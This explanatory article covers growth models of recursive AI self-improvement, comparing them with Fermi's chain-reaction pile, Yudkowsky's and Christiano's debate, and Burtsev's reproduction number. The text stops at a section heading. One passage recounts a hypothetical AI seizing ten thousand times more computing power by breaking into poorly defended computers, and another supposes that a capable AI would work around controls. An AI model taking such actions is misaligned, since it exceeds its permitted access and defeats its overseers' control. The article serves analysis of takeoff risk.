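# Chain reactions, compound investment and diminishing returns: growth models for recursive self-improvement in AI

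## What is the feedback loop, and what does a growth model of it decide?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems contribute to the research and development that produces better AI systems, which then contribute to the next round. A growth model of this loop is an equation, or a small set of equations, linking how good AI systems are now to how quickly they improve. Researchers have borrowed such models from nuclear physics, finance and the economics of innovation. Depending on the model, the loop can lead to anything from a modest speed-up that fades to runaway improvement.

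"Recursive self-improvement" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it in *When AI builds itself* (2026) to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. The wide sense suits growth models better, because a feedback loop can exist long before humans stop contributing to it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe only how long that period lasts.

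### Good's argument and the step he took for granted

The statistician Irving John Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. In another passage, reprinted in organism.earth's collection of Good quotations, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Good had already described the mechanism in 1959, and Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*,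 Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments.

Good's premises establish that an ultraintelligent machine could design one better machine. An explosion requires a long series of such steps, and Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit. The gains must also not shrink too quickly along the series. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving with each step. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

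Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Ideas may become harder to find as research proceeds, or the loop may run short of something that the machines cannot supply. In either case, the explosion might not follow. Whether it does depends on how much each machine adds and how long it takes to add it.

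### Once round the loop

In a laboratory that builds large AI models, each cycle of the feedback loop starts with an idea, such as a change to the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. A person or an AI agent turns the idea into code and tries it on a small model, where a trial takes little computing power. If the result looks good, the team repeats the experiment at larger sizes, because what works in a small model may not work in a large one. Ideas that survive go into the training run for the next full-size model. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The laboratory then compares the finished model with the old one and, if it passes, gives it to its researchers and agents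 as a tool, so the next idea comes partly from the new model.

That last hand-over closes the loop. Without it the laboratory has a better product and the same research capacity as before.

Anthropic has a standard test that covers the middle of this loop on a small scale. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This is work from inside the loop, but the test doesn't complete the loop, because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance and the small trained model plays no part in the next attempt. In the company's real research, Claude now writes most of the code, while people still do much of the work of choosing problems and judging which results to trust.

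Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its staff, chips, tests and release procedures, rather than of any single model. If a better model's code fails review, or its experiments cannot run safely, part of the gain never reaches its successor. A highly autonomous set-up can lose more of the gain than one in which people check and merge the AI's work efficiently.

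The generation time, T, is the time one trip around the loop takes. Ord takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and his examples for AI range from decades to seconds. Developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months. Changing the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, can take seconds, though the benefits of improving the scaffold alone probably run out quickly. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved system can return to research almost immediately, whereas better chips first require years of manufacturing and construction.

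The feedback loop can also run through data, not just better code. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), includes data that one generation of systems produces and the next learns from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, by training repeatedly on the results of its own search while its basic design stayed the same.

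### The growth equation

Intelligence has no agreed scale, so most growth models track algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power that training requires, so if a new method reaches the old score with half the computing power, A doubles. By one of their simple measures, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency in image recognition has grown about threefold a year since 2012, with higher estimates for recent models.

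The feedback arises because efficiency works like extra hardware. If a laboratory's models need half the computing power to run, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This is efficiency in running models, whereas existing estimates of research returns mostly concern efficiency in training them. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to weigh the two against each other, or against improvements that let a system do something no earlier system could. Ord says that a model in which A is efficiency describes a labour explosion, with ever more researchers of the same quality, and not an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound.

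The simplest equation that covers the range of possibilities is

dA/dt = c·A^p

Here t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. The constant c sets the overall pace. It stands for everything outside the loop that affects research, such as the stock of chips, and the equation holds all of that fixed. The growth exponent p describes the feedback: doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. (Ord writes r for this exponent, while Chan and colleagues use r for a different number, the returns to research effort.)

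When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. When p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential.

The difference is easiest to see in how long successive doublings take. Each one lasts 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the equation gives these lengths, in months:

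| Growth exponent p | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3/2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

The term "sublinear returns" is easy to misread. It means that p is below 1, so doubling A less than doubles the speed of progress. But as long as p is above 0, the speed still rises, so A grows faster than a straight line. With p at 1/2, A grows as the square of time. In Ord's table of solutions, an exponent of 0.999 gives growth at roughly the thousandth power of time. That is still slower than exponential growth in the long run, but it would hardly feel slow to people living through it. Progress slows in absolute terms only if p is negative.

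Economists would call p an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here, p is the percentage change in dA/dt caused by a 1% rise in A. Elasticities let researchers estimate the loop one link at a time. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, A affects its own progress by two routes. The first is direct, as past discoveries may use up the easy ideas or open the way to new ones. The second runs through capability, as more efficient algorithms make more capable AI, which finds improvements faster. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, and p is the sum of the two strengths.

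Suppose a 1% rise in A makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1%. The capability route then contributes 0.8 to p. If the direct route contributes 0.1, p is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. If it contributes 0.3, p is 1.1 and growth is faster than exponential. Small errors in measuring the links can therefore move the estimate of p from one side of 1 to the other. The links may also weaken or strengthen as A rises, in which case p is not constant.

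More chips, by contrast, raise c, which shortens every doubling in the table by the same proportion without changing the pattern along each row. The equation leaves out the generation time and treats each gain as if it fed back into the loop immediately. This simplification is acceptable only when doublings take much longer than one pass through the loop.

### Three questions that a single phrase can hide

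One question is whether AI can do the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability", achieved when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Tests of AI systems and records from inside laboratories can help answer this question, while in a growth model the answer is mostly an assumption.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate of AI progress rises while the number of people, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stay the same. In the equation, this means that p exceeds 1. Full automation does not guarantee it, because even if machines did all of the research much faster than people, the growth rate could still decline from that higher starting point. Fast progress does not prove it either, since companies that keep buying chips will see faster progress whether or not the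 loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself.

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop the process, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and the information available in training data. An accelerating loop might reach one of these after a small gain or an enormous one, and we can't tell which from the initial value of p. A loop that never accelerates can also matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human-only research.

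The phrase "intelligence explosion" tends to blur these questions because researchers use it for different answers, so two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether an explosion was under way. For Cunningham and colleagues, it means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. For Chan and colleagues, it means a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. The definition in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) refers to exponential growth, which the equation gives at p = 1 with a constant growth rate.

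A growth model chiefly answers the question about acceleration, and from that answer follow estimates of how long takeoff would last. The main candidates are:

- a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers further ones and the process sustains itself above a threshold;
- reinvested capital, in which the gains from earlier improvements go back into research and compound;
- diminishing returns, in which each improvement is harder to find than the last;
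- growth faster than exponential, in which the growth rate rises along with A.

Under any of these growth models, the feedback loop may also hit a bottleneck, which is an input whose shortage limits progress no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. Computing power for experiments could be such an input.

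## What does the nuclear chain-reaction model say?

In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission sets off others, and the average number it sets off determines whether the reaction dies away or keeps growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this as a simple model of self-improving AI in blog posts in 2008 and again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In this model, a very small change near a critical threshold can turn a process that always settles down into one that keeps growing. How fast it grows is a separate question, which depends on details of the physics that retellings often leave out.

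### From one neutron to a chain

A neutron that enters a uranium-235 nucleus can make the nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid. If it stretches far enough, the electrical repulsion between its protons overcomes the surface tension holding it together, and it splits into two lighter nuclei. Mumpower (2026), in *Nuclear fission*, puts the energy released at about 200 million electronvolts, roughly a million times that of a typical chemical reaction. The fragments also emit neutrons, which make a chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission in his report on it, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952).

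Each new neutron may escape through the surface of the uranium, be absorbed by an atom that does not split, or split another nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. With 2.2 neutrons per fission, k is 1 when about 45% of them cause another fission. Builders can raise k by using purer materials, which absorb fewer neutrons, or by making the heap bigger, so that a smaller share of the neutrons reaches the surface. Cadmium absorbs neutrons strongly, so pushing a strip of it into the heap lowers k.

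Suppose there are N(0) neutrons at the start. The next generation has k·N(0), the one after that has k·k·N(0), and so on. After n generations,

N(n) = N(0)·k^n

If k is 1.001, each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last, and after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. If k is 0.999, the number falls to about 0.005% of its starting value over the same 10,000 generations.

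Ten thousand generations take only one second if each lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) gives an example on this scale, in which a reactor's power would rise about 20,000-fold in a second if fission released all its neutrons immediately.

### Below the threshold

When k is below 1, any starting stock of neutrons dies out. But a heap of uranium never goes completely quiet, because the uranium keeps emitting a few neutrons spontaneously. Suppose this source adds S neutrons in every generation. The neutrons present at any moment are then the S that have just appeared, plus k·S descended from the previous batch, plus k²·S from the batch before that:

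N = S·(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S/(1 − k)

The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − k) because multiplying it by k gives the same series without its leading 1, so k times the sum equals the sum minus 1. This works only while k is below 1, as otherwise the series has no finite total.

The chain reaction multiplies the output of the source by 2 when k is 0.5, by 10 when k is 0.9 and by 100 when k is 0.99. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds far more output than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. The total output also takes longer to settle as k approaches 1, because more generations contribute to it.

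Fermi's team used this effect to find the threshold before they reached it. Output shoots up as k approaches 1, which makes it hard to extrapolate, but 1 divided by the output falls towards zero, and a falling line is easy to extend with a ruler. The team was stacking lumps of uranium and blocks of graphite, layer by layer, in a racquets court at the University of Chicago. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity, because a larger pile would have given a higher reading at its centre even if its materials had been no better than break-even. These are some of the values Fermi lists:

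| Layers built | Activity of the foil (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two entries in the right-hand column reaches zero at layer 55.8. Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer, using the whole series. The team stopped building at the 57th. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), he could predict the critical point days in advance "almost to the exact brick".

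The pile's foil activity rose almost 300-fold between layer 15 and layer 54, while the pile was still below the threshold. Anyone watching only the activity would have seen it rise faster and faster, with no indication of where the threshold lay.

### The run of 2 December 1942

On the day of the test, the team removed all the control rods but one and drew out the last in steps. Each time, according to the Department of Energy, the counters sped up and the recorded trace climbed, then levelled off at a height Fermi had predicted. In the middle of the afternoon, he ordered the rod out another foot and predicted that the trace would now keep climbing. He calculated the rate of rise on a slide rule, waited, and calculated it again. A constant percentage rise meant exponential growth, and so a k above 1. The run reached only about half a watt, according to *Celebrating the 80-th anniversary of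 Fermi's "Chicago Pile(s)"*, by France's atomic energy commission, the CEA.

Yudkowsky first told this story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and repeated it in 2013. In his version, k was 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and the pile ran for 28 minutes. Fermi's report also gives k as about 1.0006 for the pile with all the cadmium removed.

The doubling time is less certain. Fermi reports that the intensity of the pile in that state doubled approximately every minute and that the "relaxation time", in which intensity grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), was about two minutes. A two-minute relaxation time corresponds to a doubling every 83 seconds. Either the two-minute doubling time is actually the relaxation time, mislabelled, or the last rod was still partly in the pile that afternoon, in which case k was nearer 1.0005.

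The discrepancy hardly affects the argument about thresholds, but it greatly changes the totals. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rise of about 16,000-fold, or fourteen doublings in 28 minutes. Growth by a factor of e every two minutes would have given a rise of about 1.2 million-fold over the same period. The length of the run is also uncertain. The Department of Energy history dates it from 3:25 to 3:53, but a footnote gives 3:36 as the now accepted starting time.

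### Why the first reactor was slow

Even a doubling time of one or two minutes is surprisingly long. If each neutron generation lasted a ten-thousandth of a second, a k of 1.0006 would double the number of neutrons in about 0.12 seconds, close to the tenth of a second that Yudkowsky gives. Even if each generation lasted a thousandth of a second, the number would double in just over a second.

The pile was slower because some of its neutrons arrive late. Most are "prompt", meaning they leave the fragments almost immediately. But according to Mumpower, about 0.65% of those from uranium-235 are "delayed" and appear seconds later, when fragments undergo radioactive decay. *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (2012), a German account of reactor physics, puts the average lifetime of the fragments that release them at about 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, this delay adds about 0.08 seconds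 to each generation, hundreds of times more than the prompt neutrons take. At a k of 1.0006, the intensity takes about 1,670 generations to grow by a factor of e, or a little over two minutes, which agrees well with Fermi's relaxation time.

The pile could not have sustained a reaction without delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky uses a delayed share of 0.6%, which leaves a k of 0.9946 for the prompt neutrons alone. Every burst of prompt fissions therefore died away. The reaction continued only because delayed neutrons started new bursts, so the rate at which they arrived limited how fast it could grow.

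That changes when k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share of neutrons, which happens at roughly 1.0065. Prompt neutrons can then sustain the chain on their own, which physicists call being prompt critical. The neutron population would double in a small fraction of a second, according to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of early experiments with chain reactions. In a bomb, all of k comes from prompt neutrons, as *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains. Yudkowsky suggests a k of around 2.3 for a nuclear explosion. At that value, the neutron population grows 22,000-fold in 12 generations, which would take 10,000 generations at a k of 1.001.

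The 0.65% margin marks the point beyond which a chain reaction becomes too fast for people or mechanical rods to control, and the Chicago team had used less than a tenth of it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the 0.65% as the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes, which is too strong if "explodes" means a bomb-like explosion. *Critical Assemblies* recounts that experimenters ran chain reactions on prompt neutrons alone in early 1945 to study them, and a k of 2.3 is far beyond 1.0065.

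They also knew the margin existed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, quotes measurements of delayed neutrons from a report dated 15 May 1942, more than six months before the run.

### What stands for the neutron in AI

In Yudkowsky's version, an improvement to an AI system takes the place of the neutron, and k is the number of further improvements that each improvement brings about. He admits in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that the analogy is loose, because neutrons are all alike but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggests looking at improvements in aggregate and taking the average. By 2013 he was describing k as a return on investment. An AI system uses its thinking to develop better algorithms or hardware, these let it do more or better thinking, and k measures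 the size of that return.

Adding computing power can have the same effect as adding uranium. In a post eight days after *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system improving itself so slowly that the changes it already had in mind would take fifty years. The system then acquires perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power, by breaking into poorly defended computers or by renting it. Acquiring the machines is not itself recursive, but every later improvement to the code runs on all of them, so it contributes more to the next one, and k may rise above 1.

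Yudkowsky distinguishes three outcomes according to k. When k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". His example is an AI system whose gain is the logarithm of the work it puts in. If it starts with 1,000 units of work, its first gain is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908. When it adds this gain to the 1,000 and tries again, the gain rises only to 6.915. The next round raises it by less than 0.00001. Each increase is about a thousandth of the one before, so k is roughly 0.001.

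A k slightly above 1 gives what Yudkowsky calls "intelligence combustion", with growth like that of the world economy. Each AI system contributes only a small part of all progress, and growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

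In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even when counting only fast improvements. Yudkowsky calls such an AI system prompt critical because it can rewrite its own software or expand onto more machines without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. His main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved without exponentially more natural selection for each gain, which suggests to him that returns to better thinking need not shrink as they do in the fizzle. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI system could do the equivalent.

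He says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy and uses the pile only as a simple process to start from. He also notes that uranium won't push a control rod back out, whereas a capable AI system might work around an obstacle. Critics dispute the comparison on other grounds.

The model can also describe AI progress below the threshold. Human researchers would be the outside source, supplying new improvements at a steady rate. If each improvement led to another half an improvement through better AI tools, k would be 0.5 and total progress would be twice what people achieved alone. At a k of 0.9, it would be ten times as much. That would transform the field, but progress would still gradually stop if people stopped contributing.

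### How much warning there would be

Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the analogy concerns how a single nuclear pile behaves. This is often confused with the sudden leap in the history of explosives, when nuclear weapons proved thousands of times more potent than TNT. A pile does little as people add material until it passes the critical point, and then it reacts much faster than they assembled it. The corresponding claim about AI is that adding intelligence may have little effect until the system can sustain a chain of improvements, which then outpaces the people who built it.

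Yudkowsky has several reasons for expecting little warning. The inputs change only slightly between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006, so someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. In AI, k might also jump when a system acquires a great deal of hardware, or when it first understands the theory of AI well enough to do the work of human AI researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues that nobody understands the design of thinking machines as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody can say in advance which small change will push k above 1.

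The threshold alone gives less support to this expectation than the story suggests. Output eventually settles at about 1,700 times the source when k is 0.9994, but grows without settling when k is 1.0006. The two cases differ little at first. Over 100 generations, a starting stock of neutrons shrinks by about 6% in the first case and grows by about 6% in the second. Fermi found that with one control rod a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Operators could hold the pile steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then.

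So crossing k = 1 causes no abrupt change if k rises slowly. People lose the chance to react when k climbs well past 1 before they notice, or when the fast part of the loop can sustain itself. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends heavily on his examples of sudden jumps, though his point about ignorance holds without them. Fermi had a column of figures heading for zero at layer 56, and an AI laboratory would need a comparable measure of how much each improvement contributes to the next.

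### Constant k and the length of a generation

A chain reaction with a constant k grows exponentially and no faster, which is the case p = 1 in the growth equation. Fermi's slide-rule test relied on this. Growth would be faster than exponential only if k rose or generations got shorter as the process went on. Yudkowsky expects an AI system's improvements to make it better at finding further improvements, but that is an extra assumption about AI. His claim that such a loop must either fizzle or blow up needs a separate argument.

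The formula N(n) = N(0)·k^n counts generations, and a forecast needs years. If each generation lasts a time T, the doubling time is

T·ln 2 / ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a k of 1.001, doubling takes about 693 generations. How long that is depends entirely on T:

| Length of one generation | Doubling time at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 0.08 seconds | about a minute |
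| One day | 1.9 years |
| Six months | about 350 years |

A savings account that pays 2% a year has a k of 1.02 and a generation of one year. That k is higher than the Chicago pile's ever was, but the balance grows slowly. A nuclear reaction grows quickly because its generations are very short, so even a tiny excess over 1 can compound thousands of times before anyone can respond.

In an AI loop with six-month generations, each improvement would have to lead to about 1.41 more (a k of 1.41) for the number of improvements per generation to double in a year. With one-day generations, a k of about 1.002 would be enough. We could therefore infer very little about the speed of takeoff from a finding that k exceeds 1 in AI research unless we also knew how long a generation lasts.

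AI research mixes quick changes to scaffolds with slower changes to pretraining and chips, much as Fermi's pile mixed prompt and delayed neutrons. If the chain needs both kinds of change to sustain itself, self-improvement can grow exponentially, as the reaction in the pile did, but only as fast as training runs and chip factories allow. The explosive case that Yudkowsky describes begins when quick changes lead to enough further quick changes to sustain the chain on their own.

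## How well does the chain reaction fit AI research?

The multiplication factor, k, works for uranium because physicists know what multiplies, what determines k, and what happens to a neutron after it splits a nucleus. AI research differs from a uranium pile on each point. Some of these differences only require matching the parts of the analogy more carefully, but others change what the threshold means.

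### The leap in weapons and the start of a pile

According to Grace's figures, no explosive made by 1940 was twice as powerful as TNT. The strongest was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945, and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. The analogy with AI, however, concerns the sudden start of a single nuclear pile, not this increase in explosive power.

Grace argues that the leap in weapons can be explained without a threshold like the one in the pile. A bomb may need so much concentrated uranium to work at all that nobody could have built a weak one first. But physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation, and before that discovery nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if weapons had improved gradually over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

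Grace attributes the jump in explosive power to the source of energy. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but these were chemical, and there is no natural energy source between chemical and nuclear reactions. She sees no obvious counterpart to this gap in AI. The history of explosives is therefore poor evidence for a sudden takeoff, and anyone who expects one needs an argument about the feedback loop itself.

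### Who adds the bricks?

The arrangement of uranium and graphite in a pile sets k, which determines whether the number of neutrons grows or shrinks. Adding neutrons doesn't change k. If k is 0.99 today, it will still be 0.99 tomorrow, however many neutrons pass through the pile. It will reach 1 only if somebody adds bricks or pulls out a control rod.

In the growth equation of simple self-improvement models, dA/dt = c·A^p, efficiency (A) both grows and sets the pace of its own growth. A nuclear chain reaction would work this way if each fission also added a brick to the pile. Fire may be a closer match, since heat is both a product of burning and a cause of it. A damp log loses heat faster than burning replaces it until it is hot enough to keep itself alight, so the threshold is a level of the growing quantity itself.

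Fermi's team could leave the pile overnight at layer 50 and find it unchanged in the morning. But if capability raises k, a laboratory that uses its AI systems for research moves towards the threshold even if it adds nothing else, which makes the process harder to control.

A defender of the analogy can reply that k also depends on the reaction in real reactors once they run at useful power. The If Anyone Builds It website describes reactors designed so that overheating slows the chain reaction. It also describes a hypothetical case of the opposite, in which some unknown effect pushes k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiply, faster than anyone can drop in emergency cadmium. An unknown effect did surprise the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times its expected yield because they did not know that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would react. Fermi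 avoided many such complications by running his pile at very low power.

In a nuclear chain reaction, k can change, although the formula N(0)·k^n assumes it is constant. AI poses a harder problem because k could change in either direction. Better systems may find improvements faster, which would raise k, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, which would lower it.

Suppose each improvement initially leads to k = 1.5 more, and k then falls by 10% with each generation. The first five generations contain 1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7 improvements, after which k is below 1 and the generations shrink. Someone who measured k correctly at the start but assumed it would stay at 1.5 would predict about 58 improvements in the tenth generation after the first, instead of about 0.5.

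### Improvements last and neutrons don't

An improvement to an AI system stays in use after it has led to others, whereas a neutron is used up when it splits a nucleus. A chain reaction that dies out would therefore look quite different in AI than in uranium. In a pile with a k below 1 and no outside source of neutrons, the reaction stops and no neutrons are left. In the example above, the improvements also stop coming, but by then the laboratory has accumulated nearly 20 and keeps them all.

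The analogy can account for this if neutrons stand for the flow of new improvements and the total number of fissions so far stands for the stock. Fissions, like discoveries, aren't undone. But the match is still imperfect because a finished fission causes nothing further, whereas a good research tool can contribute to new discoveries for as long as people use it. Calculating k would mean counting every later improvement the tool contributes to and dividing the credit for each one among all the tools and people involved, and there is no obvious way to divide it.

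Long-lived improvements also make a generation harder to define. Some descendants of an improvement appear within days and others after years, so T has to be an average, as it was for the pile, which had both prompt and delayed neutrons.

### Below the threshold

The If Anyone Builds It website describes a pile with a k below 1 as just "a warm pile of bricks". That description fits AI research less well, because AI can multiply what people achieve long before it could continue the research without them.

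Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about how reassuring this should be in a long online debate in 2021. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 produce hugely different results, and that Chicago too had an almost-critical pile one hour before the critical one. He meant that a forerunner always exists, but it doesn't have to appear early or do much.

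He based his timing on human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution. By the same proportion, an AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour.

Later in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano described a milestone at which AI makes people and machines together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If human researchers are treated as the outside source, speed-ups of two, four and eight times correspond to k values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. As long as k rises without jumps, AI research would pass through all of these speed-ups before reaching the threshold, and they would be hard to miss.

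Christiano also expected AI to overtake human researchers at roughly the point when it was as fast as they were. He asked why that would happen only once AI could double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling took a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure the pace of AI research well enough to say when the two were equal. He also raised the case of a slow human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, who holds back the overall pace while everything else speeds up. Christiano answered that he meant overall output after accounting for all such delays. He accepted that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for some unrelated reason, and then one day started using it.

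The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky about how much it matters whether k is above or below 1, and Christiano about how soon the difference shows. As in the pile, a k just below 1 and a k just above 1 give similar results at first and enormously different results later. With six-month generations and a steady outside source, improvements would arrive less than 1% faster after five years at a k of 1.001 than at a k of 0.999. An hour's warning is plausible if AI generations are extremely short or if k jumps. Otherwise, AI should visibly speed up research for a long time before k reaches 1.

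### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev has built a model that keeps the threshold and drops most of the features to which critics object. It follows a research capability, x, measured by how cheaply an AI system can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. For each task, he takes the natural logarithm of the old cost divided by the new cost, and x is the weighted average over the tasks. Halving every cost adds about 0.69 to x. Capability then grows according to

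dx/dt = b·f(x)·e^Φ

The baseline pace, b (r in Burtsev's notation), reflects the people, money and chips that go into research. The function f(x) gives the productivity of direct research at capability x, and it falls as research gets harder. Φ represents the accumulated help from AI. It depends on capability a time τ earlier, because an improvement takes that long to reach researchers in a finished successor system. Without feedback, Φ is 0 and e^Φ is 1.

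Capability therefore grows and also helps set the pace of its own growth, as it should in a model where no outside operator adjusts the feedback. Human effort keeps progress going however weak the feedback is. Because Φ depends on the level of capability, earlier improvements continue to help.

Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is

R_AI = χ·a/σ

Each term describes the effect of a small increase in capability:

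- a, the recursive gain, is the percentage rise in research productivity for each 0.01 added to x, if nothing got in the way of using the better system;
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and release and reaches the successor, so it lies between 0 and 1;
- σ (sigma), the frontier hardening, is the percentage fall in the productivity of direct research for each 0.01 added to x, as further progress becomes more difficult.

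Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. When x rises by 0.01, the better system could make research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain, 1.5%, is realised. Meanwhile, research has become 2% harder, so R_AI is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the feedback doesn't offset the added difficulty. If the laboratory then finds a more efficient way to check and merge the AI's work, raising χ to 0.8, the realised gain is 2.4% and R_AI is 1.2, which is above the threshold even though the laboratory hasn't built a more capable model.

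Other accounts define the threshold differently. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes the long-accepted notion of criticality in AI as the point at which a model can train a stronger successor without humans, and that successor can do the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the threshold inside the model, in a capacity for self-reference that a system would need for its improvements to compound rather than degenerate.

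In Burtsev's model, people can remain involved in the research both below and above the threshold. Closure could fall as the volume of AI-generated work rises, because human reviewers and experimental facilities have limited capacity. A threshold that depends on the whole research system seems to fit better with how laboratories work, but nobody could identify it by testing an AI model on its own.

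### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The laboratory reaches harder problems sooner, which slows it down by an amount proportional to σ, but its researchers also have a better system, which speeds them up by an amount proportional to χ·a. The lead shrinks if hardening is the stronger effect and grows if the realised gain is stronger, in which case the larger lead produces a larger gain next time. The two effects cancel when χ·a equals σ, that is, when R_AI equals 1.

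The condition is closely related to the growth exponent p. If x is the natural logarithm of efficiency, A, then dA/dt is A times dx/dt. Suppose also that the gain and the hardening are constant and that the delay is too short to matter. Burtsev's equation then becomes

dA/dt = b·A^(1 + χa − σ)

so p is 1 + χa − σ, and it exceeds 1 exactly when R_AI does. In the example, the better checking of the AI's work raised p from 0.5 to 1.4.

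R_AI is therefore easy to confuse with Fermi's k, but a value of 1 marks a different boundary for each. The reaction in a pile with k just below 1 dies out unless something keeps supplying neutrons, whereas AI research with a constant R_AI just below 1 keeps growing almost exponentially. Above 1, the reaction grows exponentially if k is constant, while research grows faster than exponentially. An R_AI above 1 means that progress accelerates on its own, which is a more demanding condition than progress continuing.

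### More spending, same threshold

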